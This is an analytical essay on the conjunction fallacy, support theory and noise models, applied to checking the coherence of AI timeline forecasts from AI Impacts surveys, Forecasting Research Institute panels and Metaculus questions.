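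Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the conditional probability was pulling the answers up. People naturally think about how likely a diplomatic break would be if Russia invaded Poland, and that probability is high. They checked this with another version of the heart-attack problem. Students who had committed the fallacy estimated that 45% of men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. A new group, asked what percentage of the men over 55 had had one, said 59%. So people don't simply answer the conditional question by mistake, but the conditional probability seems to raise their estimates.

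The same drift would matter for AI forecasts. Suppose someone gives general AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035, and superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving by 2035 if general AI does. They should then give a 16% chance that both happen, but a reader who finds the second step convincing may settle on 40%. The essay *Burdensome Details* applies the finding to futurists' scenarios, and asks how the author of a detailed story about an arms race knows that China will start it. Each such detail lowers the story's probability, even though it makes the story easier to picture.

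### What people mean by "probable"

The psychologist Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of these so-called errors don't violate probability theory. On one long-standing view, probability refers only to how often something happens in a series of cases, so its rules don't apply to whether one particular woman is a bank teller. If this is right, AI forecasts can't be incoherent either, since each milestone arrives only once. The usual reply is the Dutch book argument, which also applies to single events.

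Gigerenzer also proposed that people reason much better about frequencies than about the probability of a single case. Tversky and Kahneman had found some support for this. When they asked what percentage of surveyed men fitted two descriptions, 65% of 147 students gave a higher figure for "over 55 and had a heart attack" than for "had a heart attack". When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% of 117 students did the same. The rate was 11% in a group that first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

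In all of these versions, each student answered both questions and could notice the conflict. Kahneman and Tversky later gave the two questions about Linda to different groups. Even when the questions asked for frequencies, the group asked about "bank tellers and active feminists" gave a higher average than the group asked about "bank tellers". Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of Gigerenzer, objected that "and" can mean "or", as in "we invited friends and colleagues". In Hertwig's study with groups of 30, the average estimates per 1,000 women like Linda were 132 "bank tellers", 337 "bank tellers and active feminists" and 125 "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

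Hertwig and Kahneman then designed experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as the arbiter who collected the data. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, report three of them. Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description. The average estimates were:

| Description | One other category to judge | No other categories | Five other categories, ranked first |
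|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Hertwig had predicted that the wording "and are" would remove the effect, because nobody could read it as "or", but it did so only when participants judged the description by itself. Kahneman thought that comparing several categories encourages people to judge by resemblance. For a second character, James, a rebellious artist type who might or might not be a Republican, the third experiment found an effect but the first did not.

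Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the study online with 1,032 participants and a preregistered plan. They included no other categories, as in the earlier condition where Hertwig's wording had worked. The average estimate was 9.9 out of 100 for bank tellers, 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists", and 19.6 for "bank tellers and are feminists". The ambiguity of "and" therefore can't explain the effect for Linda. There was again no effect for James, with estimates of 18.4 for Republicans and about 15 for both conjunctions.

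These results suggest that the conjunction fallacy is real, but that its strength depends on the character described, the surrounding questions and whether the same person sees both events. Asking for frequencies instead of probabilities reduces it, but this is hard to do for AI. A forecaster can picture 100 women like Linda, but "100 worlds like ours in which someone builds general AI" is a thought experiment with no cases to count.

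### Splitting an event into parts

The wording of a question also matters when no conjunction is involved. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a certain "support", which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. If s(A) and s(B) are the supports of two rival descriptions, the judged probability of A rather than B is

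s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The theory's central claim is that listing the possibilities inside a description, or "unpacking" it, generally raises its support. Suppose a forecaster's support is 2 for "superintelligence arrives by 2040" and 3 for "it does not". The forecast is then 2/(2+3), or 40%. If the question lists reasons it might not arrive (regulators stop it, chips run short, a war interrupts research, or something else), the support for "it does not" might rise to 5, and the forecast would fall to 29%. If the question instead lists several ways superintelligence could arrive, and this doubles the support for arrival while the other side stays at 3, the forecast rises to 57%.

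*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. The doctors read about a young woman with abdominal pain and gave probabilities for possible diagnoses. Half of them saw two diagnoses and "none of the above". The others saw three more diagnoses, which "none of the above" had covered in the short list. Doctors gave "none of the above" 50% in the short list, but gave the possibilities it covered a total of 69% in the long list. The average for gastroenteritis, which was in both lists, fell from 31% to 16%.

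A second study resembles a forecast of dates. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of the four has to happen, but the averages add up to 164%. When the researchers asked 149 medical students about only two possibilities, survival and death in hospital, the averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%.

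By analogy, if four panels of experts each judged the chance that general AI will arrive in a different period, their probabilities could add up to far more than 100% without any panel contradicting itself. If one panel judged "by 2040" and another "not by 2040", their probabilities would probably add up to close to 100%. Surveys of AI researchers also have wording effects, which depend on how a question divides up jobs and years.

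Unpacking an event doesn't always raise its judged probability. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that listing typical examples of an event had no effect, while listing unusual ones lowered its judged probability (*Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*). In six studies, Redden and Frederick (2011) found that extra detail can make an event seem less likely, especially if people would have thought of the details anyway (*Unpacking Unpacking*). They argue that longer descriptions are harder to take in, and that people treat the difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. A list of routes to superintelligence could therefore lower a forecast if the routes are far-fetched or already familiar.

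The diagnoses in these experiments were alternative ways for the patient to be ill, any one of which was enough, whereas every link in a milestone chain is necessary. Splitting "superintelligence by 2040" into six required steps draws attention to six places where it could fail, so it works much like unpacking "it does not arrive". Support theory would then predict a lower forecast from the steps than from the plain question.

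### Errors from random noise

Some of these patterns could arise without any reliance on resemblance or stories. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, assume that people follow probability theory but misread their own memories at random. To judge the chance of an event, a person counts the remembered cases in which it happened. Each case has a small probability d of being misread, so that a "yes" counts as a "no" or the reverse. If the true probability is P, the average estimate is

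(1 − 2d) × P + d.

When d, the chance of misreading a case, is 0.1, a true 90% becomes 82% on average and a true 2% becomes about 12%. "Yes" and "no" cases are equally likely to be misread, but an event that nearly always happens has more "yes" cases to misread. Estimates therefore move towards 50%, a pattern that psychologists had already observed and called conservatism. The model also explains why estimates for two opposites add up to 100% while estimates for longer lists add up to more, since each additional part adds its own upward bias.

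The model produces conjunction fallacies by chance. Suppose an earlier milestone has a true probability of 30% and a later one 27%. If a person consults 100 memories for each and d is 0.1, they will judge the later milestone more likely roughly a quarter of the time. If the later milestone's true probability is 15%, this will almost never happen. People are therefore most likely to misorder milestones when the earlier one almost guarantees the later one, but this is also where the error matters least, because the two probabilities should be close anyway.

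Costello and Watts tested the model using the sum P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), which is zero for any two events. Because two terms are added and two subtracted, the average effect of noise should cancel. In their experiments, the sum averaged very close to zero, even though people's separate estimates showed the usual biases. This is hard to explain if people ignore the rules of probability.

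The model fits the size of the conjunction fallacy less well. It allows an error rate of at most 50%, but Tversky and Kahneman found a rate of 85% for Linda. Costello and Watts attribute the higher rates to flaws in the original task, and point to later studies with bets or clearer options in which between 10% and 50% of people made the error. In a published comment, Crupi and Tentori (2016) disputed the model's explanation of the well-known biases. The model also implies that if d is the same for every event, the average estimate for a conjunction can't exceed the average for one of its parts, but in the replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues it was almost twice as high. Costello and Watts accept that d might differ between simple and combined events, which would allow such a result.

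The Tel Aviv physicians' estimates don't fit the simple version either. The model's average estimate can never be lower than d, so the physicians' average of 14% for death in hospital means that d is at most about 0.14. The model's estimates for the four outcomes would then add up to no more than about 128%, but the physicians' estimates added up to 164%. Probably noise explains part of the inconsistency in people's forecasts, and resemblance or attention explains the rest.

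### The whole chain and the separate steps

These findings suggest that people will tend to overestimate the probability of a vivid chain of AI milestones when they judge it as a single story. When they judge a chain step by step, they can underestimate its probability, because they avoid probabilities near 100% and the shortfalls multiply.

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, studied how people judge chains as a whole, without any story to make them vivid. Participants chose between gambles. One, for example, paid if they drew a red marble seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag in which 90% of the marbles were red. Another paid if they drew a red marble once from a bag that was half red. Most people preferred the seven draws, although the chance of winning was 48% (0.9⁷), compared with 50% for the single draw. They also preferred the single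 draw to a gamble with a 52% chance, which paid if they drew at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag with 10% red marbles. People keep their estimates for a compound event too close to the probability of its components, so they overrate events that need every step to succeed and underrate events that need only one.

In the marble gambles, people knew the probability of each step and erred only in combining them, so multiplying the probabilities corrects the error. AI forecasters also have to estimate the probability of each step, and those estimates may be biased too. The noise model gives a rough estimate of both errors. The table uses d = 0.1 and six steps with the same true probability. It also assumes that the model applies to conditional probabilities, which Costello and Watts don't claim.

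| True chance of each step | True chance of all six | Average estimate of the whole chain | Average product of six separate estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 53% | 30% |
| 70% | 12% | 19% | 8% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 11% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 0.07% | 10% | 0.15% |

For likely steps, the direct estimate is about right and the product is much too low. For unlikely steps, the product is closer, and the direct estimate is far too high because people rarely give probabilities as small as the true one. A large gap between the two therefore doesn't show which one to trust. The product is more suspect when the steps are near 90%, and the direct estimate is more suspect when modest steps multiply to a tiny product. A persuasive story would push the direct estimate higher still.

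### Trained and skilled forecasters

Statistical training helps when the conflict is visible. Tversky and Kahneman gave the direct comparison about Linda to 64 social science graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. On a rating scale, 36% committed the fallacy, compared with 82% of undergraduates. But when separate groups judged the conjunction and its part, the decision science students did no better than others. Training seems to teach people to apply the rule once they notice it is relevant, without changing their first impression. The professionals in Istanbul saw only one question each, so they had no chance to notice that the rule applied.

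People with a record of accurate forecasts may have better first impressions. In *Superforecasting* (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe a test that Mellers ran with participants in a large forecasting tournament. Kahneman had expected the forecasters to neglect scope, meaning their answers would hardly change with the size or time span of what they were judging. One group estimated the chance that Syrian president Bashar al-Assad's regime would fall within three months, and another the chance that it would fall within six. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six, while superforecasters gave 15% and 24%.

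If the risk was the same in each quarter, a 15% chance over three months implies about 28% over six, so the superforecasters were close to consistent. For the ordinary forecasters, 40% over three months implies 64% over six, but their six-month forecast was barely different from their three-month one. If people answered questions about AI as the ordinary forecasters did, separate groups asked about 2030 and 2040 would give similar probabilities. Any curve drawn through their answers would be too flat, and its median date would depend heavily on which years the survey asked about.

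The superforecasters' advantage may not carry over to AI. Their median forecast for explosive growth was lower for 2100 than for 2070, perhaps because of how the questions were worded. The Syria questions covered a few months of events that forecasters could follow in the news, and the tournament regularly told participants how accurate they had been, which nobody can yet do for forecasts about 2070.

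### From bank tellers to superintelligence

The laboratory results apply to some kinds of AI forecasting better than others. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, and they warned that the results don't show how common such errors are in general. Many AI surveys and forecasting platforms let the same person see several related questions, which is when the fallacy is weakest. A published scenario is more like the Istanbul study, because readers judge a detailed story with no plain version beside it.

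Costello and Watts cite experiments in which people committed the conjunction fallacy when they judged imaginary aliens on other planets, about whom they had no stereotypes, and when they bet on unique future events. These results are evidence that resemblance isn't the only cause of the fallacy. The tasks are also closer to forecasting superintelligence than the Linda problem is, which suggests that people can make the same error about unprecedented topics.

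The size of the effect is much harder to apply to AI forecasts. The forecasters in Istanbul gave the events average probabilities below 0.5%, and at that level a small absolute change more than triples the figure. Many AI milestones now get probabilities between 20% and 80%, which leaves less room for a story to multiply them. The later links of a chain, such as a catastrophe after superintelligence, often get only a few percent, so they are probably the most affected.

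Experimenters can also check judgments against correct answers, which AI forecasters don't have. An experimenter can calculate the chance of drawing seven red marbles or look up how many patients survive a heart attack, and so tell which judgment was wrong and by how much. The experiments give reasons to expect inconsistent forecasts for a chain of AI milestones and some idea of the direction of the inconsistency, but they can't provide a correction factor.

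## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers about future milestones in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It gave different wordings of the same question to randomly chosen groups, so the surveys also work as experiments on how wording affects AI researchers' answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the two later rounds. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts contacted researchers who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Of these, 2,778 took part, or 15% of those contacted according to the paper's preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

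Each respondent made three forecasts per milestone, each pairing a year with a probability. Half of the respondents were given fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the probability that the milestone would be feasible by each one. The other half were given fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to reach each probability of being feasible.

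The researchers then fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points. Gamma curves are lopsided curves often used to model waiting times, with one adjustable number for the shape and another for the scale. The researchers averaged everyone's curves year by year, so the published date is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%.

Curve fitting matters most for respondents who think a milestone is far off. Suppose a respondent gives 10% for 10 years, 19% for 20 years and 41% for 50 years. A gamma curve fits these points almost exactly and crosses 50% after 66 years, a date the respondent never gave. Every gamma curve also eventually approaches 100%, so it can't represent someone who thinks the probability levels off at 41% because the milestone may never arrive.

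### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The fixed-probabilities and fixed-years wordings should produce the same curve. Someone who gives high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance within 17 years should also answer 50% when asked about 17 years from now. But in 2023 the fixed-probabilities group's curve reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, while the fixed-years group's curve reached it after 34 years, in 2057. If the yearly chance of arrival were constant, the chance of HLMI by 2043 would be 56% on the first curve and 33% on the second.

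Respondents received one of the wordings at random, so the wording probably caused most of the difference. AI Impacts found the same effect in 2016 and 2022. In 2023 the effect was larger than the 11-year gap between respondents who had studied in Asia and everyone else.

The cause is less clear. Under the fixed-probabilities wording, every respondent must name a year by which they would be 90% sure of the milestone, which encourages them to assume it will happen. Under the fixed-years wording, they can answer 30% even for the longest period. The neglect of time spans seen in the Syria experiment would also flatten a curve drawn from answers to the fixed-years wording.

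Grace and colleagues don't know which wording is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally. The combined forecast reaches 50% after 24 years, in 2047, compared with 37 years in the 2022 survey. The wording can't explain this shift, because both surveys used the same weights, and even the later of the two 2023 forecasts was earlier than the combined 2022 forecast.

### Every task and every occupation

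The larger inconsistency is between forecasts for two milestones that sound almost identical, HLMI and full automation of labor. HLMI is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor is reached when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both, AI Impacts told respondents to consider what is feasible, not what companies will adopt, and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

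If an occupation is a complex task, or a bundle of tasks, HLMI entails full automation of labor. The date for full automation should then be no later than the date for HLMI. In all three surveys it was far later:

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

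The 10% dates in 2023 were also in the wrong order, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation. Averaging probabilities preserves order, so it can't explain this. The result also doesn't show that many individuals contradicted themselves. The HLMI question was answered by 1,714 people and the full automation question by 774, so at least 940 of the first group did not answer the second. As with the forecasters in Istanbul, the conflict appears when separate groups answer the two questions.

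Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they list several possibilities. Respondents may think that occupations involve something beyond their tasks, or that occupations include physical work and tasks don't. They may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when employers would actually replace all workers. Adoption could take decades, so this would explain a long delay, but the published date would then be a forecast of adoption, although AI Impacts asked about feasibility.

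The two forecasts may also differ because only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents could therefore allow for a war or a ban on AI research when forecasting full automation, but not when forecasting HLMI. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference. On a straight line between its 10% and 50% dates, HLMI has a 30% chance by 2037, assuming no disruption, while full automation has only a 10% chance. If HLMI entails full automation, the chance of no disruption by 2037 can be at most one third. Respondents would then have had to think a major disruption of science by that date at least two-thirds likely, and few of them can have believed that.

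The order of the questions may matter more. Before respondents estimated a date for full automation of labor, they estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They also named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last automated, and estimated when that would happen. They most often chose computer and mathematical jobs, followed by jobs in the sciences. The HLMI group did not get these questions. Support theory would predict later dates from people who have just thought about the jobs that are hardest to automate.

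The later date isn't necessarily worse. "Every task" in the HLMI question includes the hardest task, but respondents may picture typical tasks and answer too early, in which case the prompts corrected a mistake. Alternatively, the list of hard jobs may have made obstacles look larger than they are. The survey results don't show which explanation is correct.

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents what fraction of the progress needed for human-level performance their own area of AI had made since they began working in it. If an area covered a fifth of the distance in five years, the rest would take 20 more years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for full automation. HLMI requires human-level performance in every area, so a typical area should reach that level before HLMI arrives. On the other hand, the projection assumes a constant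 pace, and 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Both waits shrank by about 35%, from 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 years to 93 for full automation. Respondents seem to have shortened both timelines without resolving the inconsistency between them, since they forecast full automation to be almost four times as far away as HLMI in both years.

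### What follows human-level AI

AI Impacts also asked how soon after HLMI AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 10% chance that this would happen within two years and a 60% chance within 30 years. An older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), similarly found that experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after high-level machine intelligence.

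If HLMI has a 50% chance by 2047 and vastly superhuman AI has a 60% chance of following within 30 years, there is at least a 30% chance of vastly superhuman AI by 2077. The chance that HLMI arrives after 2047 and vastly superhuman AI still follows by 2077 would add to this. The calculation treats the group's figures as one person's beliefs and assumes that the gap doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives.

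The chain's last link is harmful consequences. Each respondent answered one of three questions about the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Respondents also considered a future in which HLMI exists and divided 100% among possible outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The 2023 answers were:

| Event | Median | Average |
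|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if HLMI exists | 5% | 9% |

Extinction caused by losing control of advanced AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. But respondents gave it a higher probability in both 2022 and 2023. In 2022, the averages were 20.5% for extinction through loss of control and 15.7% for extinction from AI advances in general. The 2023 difference is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance differences between the randomly assigned groups are unlikely to explain it. Naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine, as mentioning an invasion of Poland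 did for the forecasters in Istanbul.

The conditional question is harder to reconcile with the rest. A person who gave the average answers would see a 9% chance of an extremely bad outcome if HLMI exists, and a 16% chance that AI causes extinction or disempowerment. If this person thought HLMI had an 80% chance of ever arriving, the futures with HLMI would contribute at most 0.8 × 9%, or about 7 points, to the 16%. The other 9 points would have to come from the 20% of futures without HLMI, so AI would need to be about 44% likely to destroy or disempower humanity in a world where it never matched human workers.

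Some respondents may not regard disempowerment as extremely bad, which would remove part of the conflict, but the question format is the more likely cause. People tend to give extinction a lower probability when they have to divide 100% among several outcomes than when they judge extinction alone, as support theory would predict.

Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, defends the survey by noting that every respondent considered something like extinction in two ways, and that the medians were all 5% except for one at 10%. This is good evidence that the typical researcher doesn't regard the risk as negligible, but weaker evidence for any particular figure, since the averages range from 9% to 19%. In research that Grace and colleagues cite, Karger and others found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the question format. The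 lower estimates came from people who had seen example odds of rare events. AI researchers are used to numbers and may be less influenced by question format, but nobody has shown that it doesn't affect their answers.

### Newer surveys

The AI Impacts dates are now three years old, and newer surveys have asked other groups. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most of those surveyed expect AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards. The AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave only a 10% chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow HLMI within two years. The two groups work in different professions and answered at different times, so the difference between their forecasts is a disagreement rather than an inconsistency.

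*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, when AI Impacts asked which pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic, only 35% chose a slower one. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough. But if support for a halt has grown, the HLMI question's assumption that nothing disrupts science matters more, because a deliberate halt might count as a disruption. Respondents who therefore assume there will be no halt would give an earlier date than they expect.

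The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now surveys a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts and the general public. The panel also includes superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

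Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Then, assuming this would happen, they gave the year. AGI meant a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It could cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labor.

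The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, if it happens, a median year of 2050. The quartiles were 2039 and 2065, meaning a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. It is easy to read this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, but the dates apply only to the 80% of futures in which the panel agrees before 2100. The overall probabilities are lower:

- 0.8 × 25% = 20% by 2039
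- 0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050
- 0.8 × 75% = 60% by 2065

The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. That is halfway between the 50% and 75% points, so a straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts the unconditional median at about 2057. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, which means a 40% unconditional chance by 2047.

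These products are approximate, since crowd medians need not follow the product rule. The error could be large if many panelists thought AGI would come either soon or never. Anyone with the individual answers could instead multiply each person's figures and then take the median.

No pair of answers to this question can be incoherent, because any probability of agreement is compatible with any conditional date. This helps the forecasters, but it also means their answers can't reveal confusion. The 2022 tournament and its follow-up survey could reveal it because they included overlapping milestones. The superforecasters' very different answers for "advanced AI" and AGI drew attention to the definitions.

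The panel's AGI is closer to the follow-up survey's cheap substitute for human labor than to the tournament's list of tests, although it leaves out physical work. Between the follow-up survey and the panel, superforecasters went from a 13% chance by 2070 to a 40% chance by 2047 in about four years. Some of the change must come from the panel's easier definition, and the two groups of superforecasters may not consist of the same people. The tournament's superforecasters also put advanced AI 14 years later than its experts did, while the panel's superforecasters put AGI three years earlier than its experts did.

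In the eighth wave, experts also rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9, comparable to agriculture, or level 10, comparable to the rise of humans. That is well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The two forecasts are compatible if there is around a 15% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture without outperforming most professionals. Part of the difference may also come from comparing an average with a figure based on medians.

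### A share mistaken for a probability

An earlier question from the same panel caused a misunderstanding. The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer, among other things. The institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), initially reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

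Instead of that probability, the panelists had estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched the state of AI. The institute used this format, known as intersubjective resolution, because a later vote of the panel can settle which scenario has happened and no objective test can.

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the institute had published the post, objected that nobody can derive a probability from these answers. The blogger titotal published a detailed account of the error. The objection is correct, because experts who assign different probabilities to a rapid majority could all answer 23%. One might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and therefore give no chance to a majority for it. Another might see a 23% chance that everyone chooses it. A third might see a 46% chance that just over half the panel chooses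 it and a 54% chance that nobody does.

A scenario can also be the closest match without fully coming true. A panelist could reasonably choose "rapid" in 2030 if AI had surpassed every software engineer but had not cured any diseases.

The institute accepted the criticism and corrected both the post and the panel's report. In the corrected versions, the average expert predicts that 23% of panelists will say the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

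The panel's 23% figure for the rapid scenario by 2030 is a share of votes, and reading it as a probability makes the panel seem to contradict itself. A system that fits the rapid scenario would come close to AGI, so experts who gave that scenario a 23% chance by 2030 should give AGI a similar chance by then, unless they thought a near miss was likely. But the panel's AGI forecast reaches only about 20%, and not until 2039. The AGI question also depends on a future vote, but it gives a true probability because panelists judged the chance that more than half would agree.

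The distinction also affects later links. In a more recent wave, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* found that experts' forecasts imply a risk of deadly AI-related catastrophe five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. Calculating the overall risk requires weighting each scenario by its probability. With a weight of 23%, the rapid scenario adds 1.15 times the slow scenario's risk to the total. But if a rapid world is one in which most panelists choose "rapid", the 23% share is consistent with any weight from 0% to 46%, so the rapid scenario could add between zero and 2.3 times the slow scenario's risk.

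### Near-term forecasts and distant dates

Respondents can also contradict themselves by expecting fast progress this year and slow progress afterwards without a reason for the change. The panel's eighth wave can be checked for this. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, in hours of human expert work. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and gave a 50% chance that AI would reach eight hours by 2030.

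Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. For AI to reach eight hours in 2030 instead, progress would have to slow to less than a quarter of that speed from the start of 2027. The superforecasters' figures are more consistent. They expected 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2028, which requires only a modest slowdown. The public expected 3 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2037.

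These medians break no rule of probability, because an expert can reasonably expect a slowdown due to constraints such as a shortage of chips or data. But before the survey closed, there was already evidence that the near-term forecast might be too low. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which managed tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In another wave, the median expert predicted 14% accuracy on a benchmark of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from newer results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A panelist who raises the near-term forecast but keeps the same AGI date is assuming an even sharper slowdown, or a weaker connection between benchmarks and AGI.

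The second assumption is common and coherent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The later group predicted 2025's results slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI also notes that large benchmark gains may or may not lead to wider effects on society. Two forecasters can therefore agree on next year's scores and still be decades apart on HLMI if one assigns a much lower probability to AI replacing human workers given high scores, and another year of benchmark results won't settle that disagreement.

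## Linked questions on forecasting platforms

Survey respondents usually answer once and never see how their answers fit with other questions. On a public forecasting platform, anyone can open every question in a chain, compare them and revise their answers, so inconsistencies should be easier to remove. The Metaculus chain is a good test. In mid-2026, Metaculus listed these forecasts:

| | Lower quartile (25%) | Median | Upper quartile (75%) | Forecasters |
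|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 23 September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 1 November 2029 | about 1,800 |
| General AI | 26 March 2028 | 8 November 2030 | October 2036 | about 1,900 |
| Months from weakly general to superintelligent AI | 8.45 | 28.1 | 117 | 357 |

Copies of the list saved in late July and late October 2026 have identical figures, to the day. With so many forecasters, the dates would normally change over three months, so all the figures, including the 28-month gap, are probably from July or earlier. By early December the median for general AI had moved to 15 April 2030.

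Adding 28.1 months to 3 September 2027 gives early January 2030. That puts superintelligence ten months before general AI, even though general AI sounds like the easier milestone. With the December date for general AI, the difference falls to about three months, if the other two medians haven't moved.

### Whether superintelligence requires general AI

The order matters only if a superintelligent system would also count as general AI. The question by casens requires such a system to match the best humans at anything people could do in 2021. That includes all the conditions for general AI, since these are "all completable by at least some humans", according to the wording preserved by Longterm Wiki.

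Two small loopholes could delay general AI, but neither explains a difference of ten months. A superintelligent system may need a few days to learn a task, which could delay general AI by up to a week. General AI also has to be announced, so a company might reveal a superintelligent system before anyone had tested whether it could assemble a model Ferrari. But a credible statement from the developers can be enough to settle the general AI question, so this delay should also be short.

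### What the medians allow

Even so, the three medians don't contradict each other, because medians need not add up. Suppose a forecaster thinks three futures are equally likely:

| | Weakly general AI | Gap | Superintelligence | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First future | March 2027 | 60 months | March 2032 | June 2031 |
| Second future | September 2027 | 28 months | January 2030 | November 2029 |
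| Third future | September 2029 | 20 months | May 2031 | November 2030 |
| Median | September 2027 | 28 months | May 2031 | November 2030 |

General AI comes before superintelligence in every future, and the three medians that Metaculus publishes match the real ones to the month. This works because the future in which general AI arrives earliest also has the longest gap before superintelligence.

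The quartiles provide a stricter test, but the result depends on how the arrival date and the gap are related. If an early arrival always goes with a short gap, the quartiles can be added together. Superintelligence then has a 25% chance of arriving by June 2027, nine months before general AI reaches 25%, and a 50% chance by January 2030. Only the upper quartiles are in the right order, with general AI in October 2036 and superintelligence in August 2039.

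If the gap is independent of the arrival date, many early arrivals have long gaps after them, and the median for superintelligence moves to about early 2032. Smooth curves drawn through the published quartiles give these rough probabilities:

| Arrival by | General AI | Superintelligence, if the gap is independent | Superintelligence, if early arrival means a short gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2028 | 25% | 20% | 35% |
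| 8 November 2030 | 50% | 43% | 54% |
| October 2036 | 75% | 65% | 71% |

If the gap between general AI and superintelligence doesn't depend on when general AI arrives, the probability of superintelligence stays below that of general AI at all three dates. If early arrival means a short gap, the probability of superintelligence is higher by ten percentage points in 2028 and four in 2030, which is incoherent. Even a moderate link between early arrival and short gaps would make it higher in 2028.

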